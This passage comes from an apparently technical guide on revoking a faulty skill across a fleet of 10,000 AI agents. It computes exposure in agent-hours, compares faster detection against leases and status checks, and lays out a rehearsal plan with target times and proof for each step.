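A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, but its cause matters more than the new percentage. If the agent failed because it had restored an old backup, the operator should check every agent that uses the same backup.

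### Exposure from first fault to last agent

So far, the exposure of the example fleet has started at the revocation. Suppose the skill was bad for 48 hours before that, while people noticed the problem and decided what to do. All 10,000 agents were using it, which adds 480,000 agent-hours to the 103,000 that accumulate during delivery. Adding the *W* hours before the revocation to the earlier formula for delivery gives

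exposure = *NW* + *N*(1 − *u*)*T*/2 + *NuD*/2.

| Improvement | Before the revocation | After it | Total agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 480,000 | 103,000 | 583,000 |
| Check status every five minutes | 480,000 | 84,000 | 564,000 |
| Add a 24-hour lease | 480,000 | at most 31,000 | at most 511,000 |
| Halve the time to detect and decide | 240,000 | 103,000 | 343,000 |
| Add the lease and halve the time | 240,000 | at most 31,000 | at most 271,000 |

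The lease saves at least 72,000 agent-hours, while halving the first delay saves 240,000. The lease can't help during the first 48 hours, because the approval service has no record of the fault yet and keeps renewing the skill. Acting just over seven hours sooner would save as much as the lease does.

Delivering the revocation causes more exposure than the delay before it only if the operator detects the fault and decides to revoke within about ten hours. If that delay lasted three weeks, as in the Paperclip campaign, the example fleet would accumulate more than five million agent-hours of exposure before the revocation, and delivery would account for about 2% of the total.

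Part of the first delay may be easy to remove. If deciding takes 12 of the 48 hours, having someone on call who can order a temporary suspension within an hour avoids 110,000 agent-hours of exposure, more than the total during delivery. This requires only a rule about who may give the order, not new technology.

The lease is still worth having for the agents that nobody can reach.

### A rehearsal plan

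The operator can use the same figures to set target times for a rehearsal. Suppose the goal is to cut the total from 583,000 agent-hours to about 150,000. With the lease, delivery takes up to 31,000 of those, which leaves 119,000, or about 12 hours, for detecting the fault and suspending the skill. The next two targets follow from the four-hour checks and the 24-hour lease, and the last from the longest absence, 14 days. The targets for secrets and sample tests depend on staffing, so they may need to change after the first rehearsal.

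| Step | Target | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the marker | 10 hours after its release | A report from staff who didn't know the date |
| The person on call suspends the skill | 2 hours after the report | The signed order |
| Connected agents stop | 4 hours after the order | The hashes that sessions have loaded |
| Unreachable agents stop | 24 hours after the order | Agents that staff disconnected on purpose |
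| Staff replace the secrets within reach | 24 hours after the order | Services that refuse the old ones |
| Staff clear memories and test 300 random agents | 3 days after the order | No marker in searches or replayed tasks |
| Staff account for every silent agent | 14 days after the order | An inventory with no "unknown" entries |

Because the marker is harmless, the operator can run the first four steps on the live fleet every few months. For the fifth, it can replace a few real secrets each time and use the time taken to estimate how long replacing all of them would take. The operator might run the whole plan once a year. At least one rehearsal should start on a Saturday, because certificate revocations slowed at weekends after Heartbleed. Another should simulate a mistaken revocation by revoking a good skill, to measure how quickly staff can restore it.

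A harmless marker will produce fewer complaints than a real fault, so a missed first target may be partly due to the marker being harmless. If nobody has noticed the marker after 10 hours, the operator can start the later steps with a mock report.

When a rehearsal misses several targets, the operator can use the formula to choose what to fix first. In this fleet, each extra hour before the suspension adds 10,000 agent-hours, each extra hour between status checks adds 4,750, and each extra hour on the lease adds at most 500.
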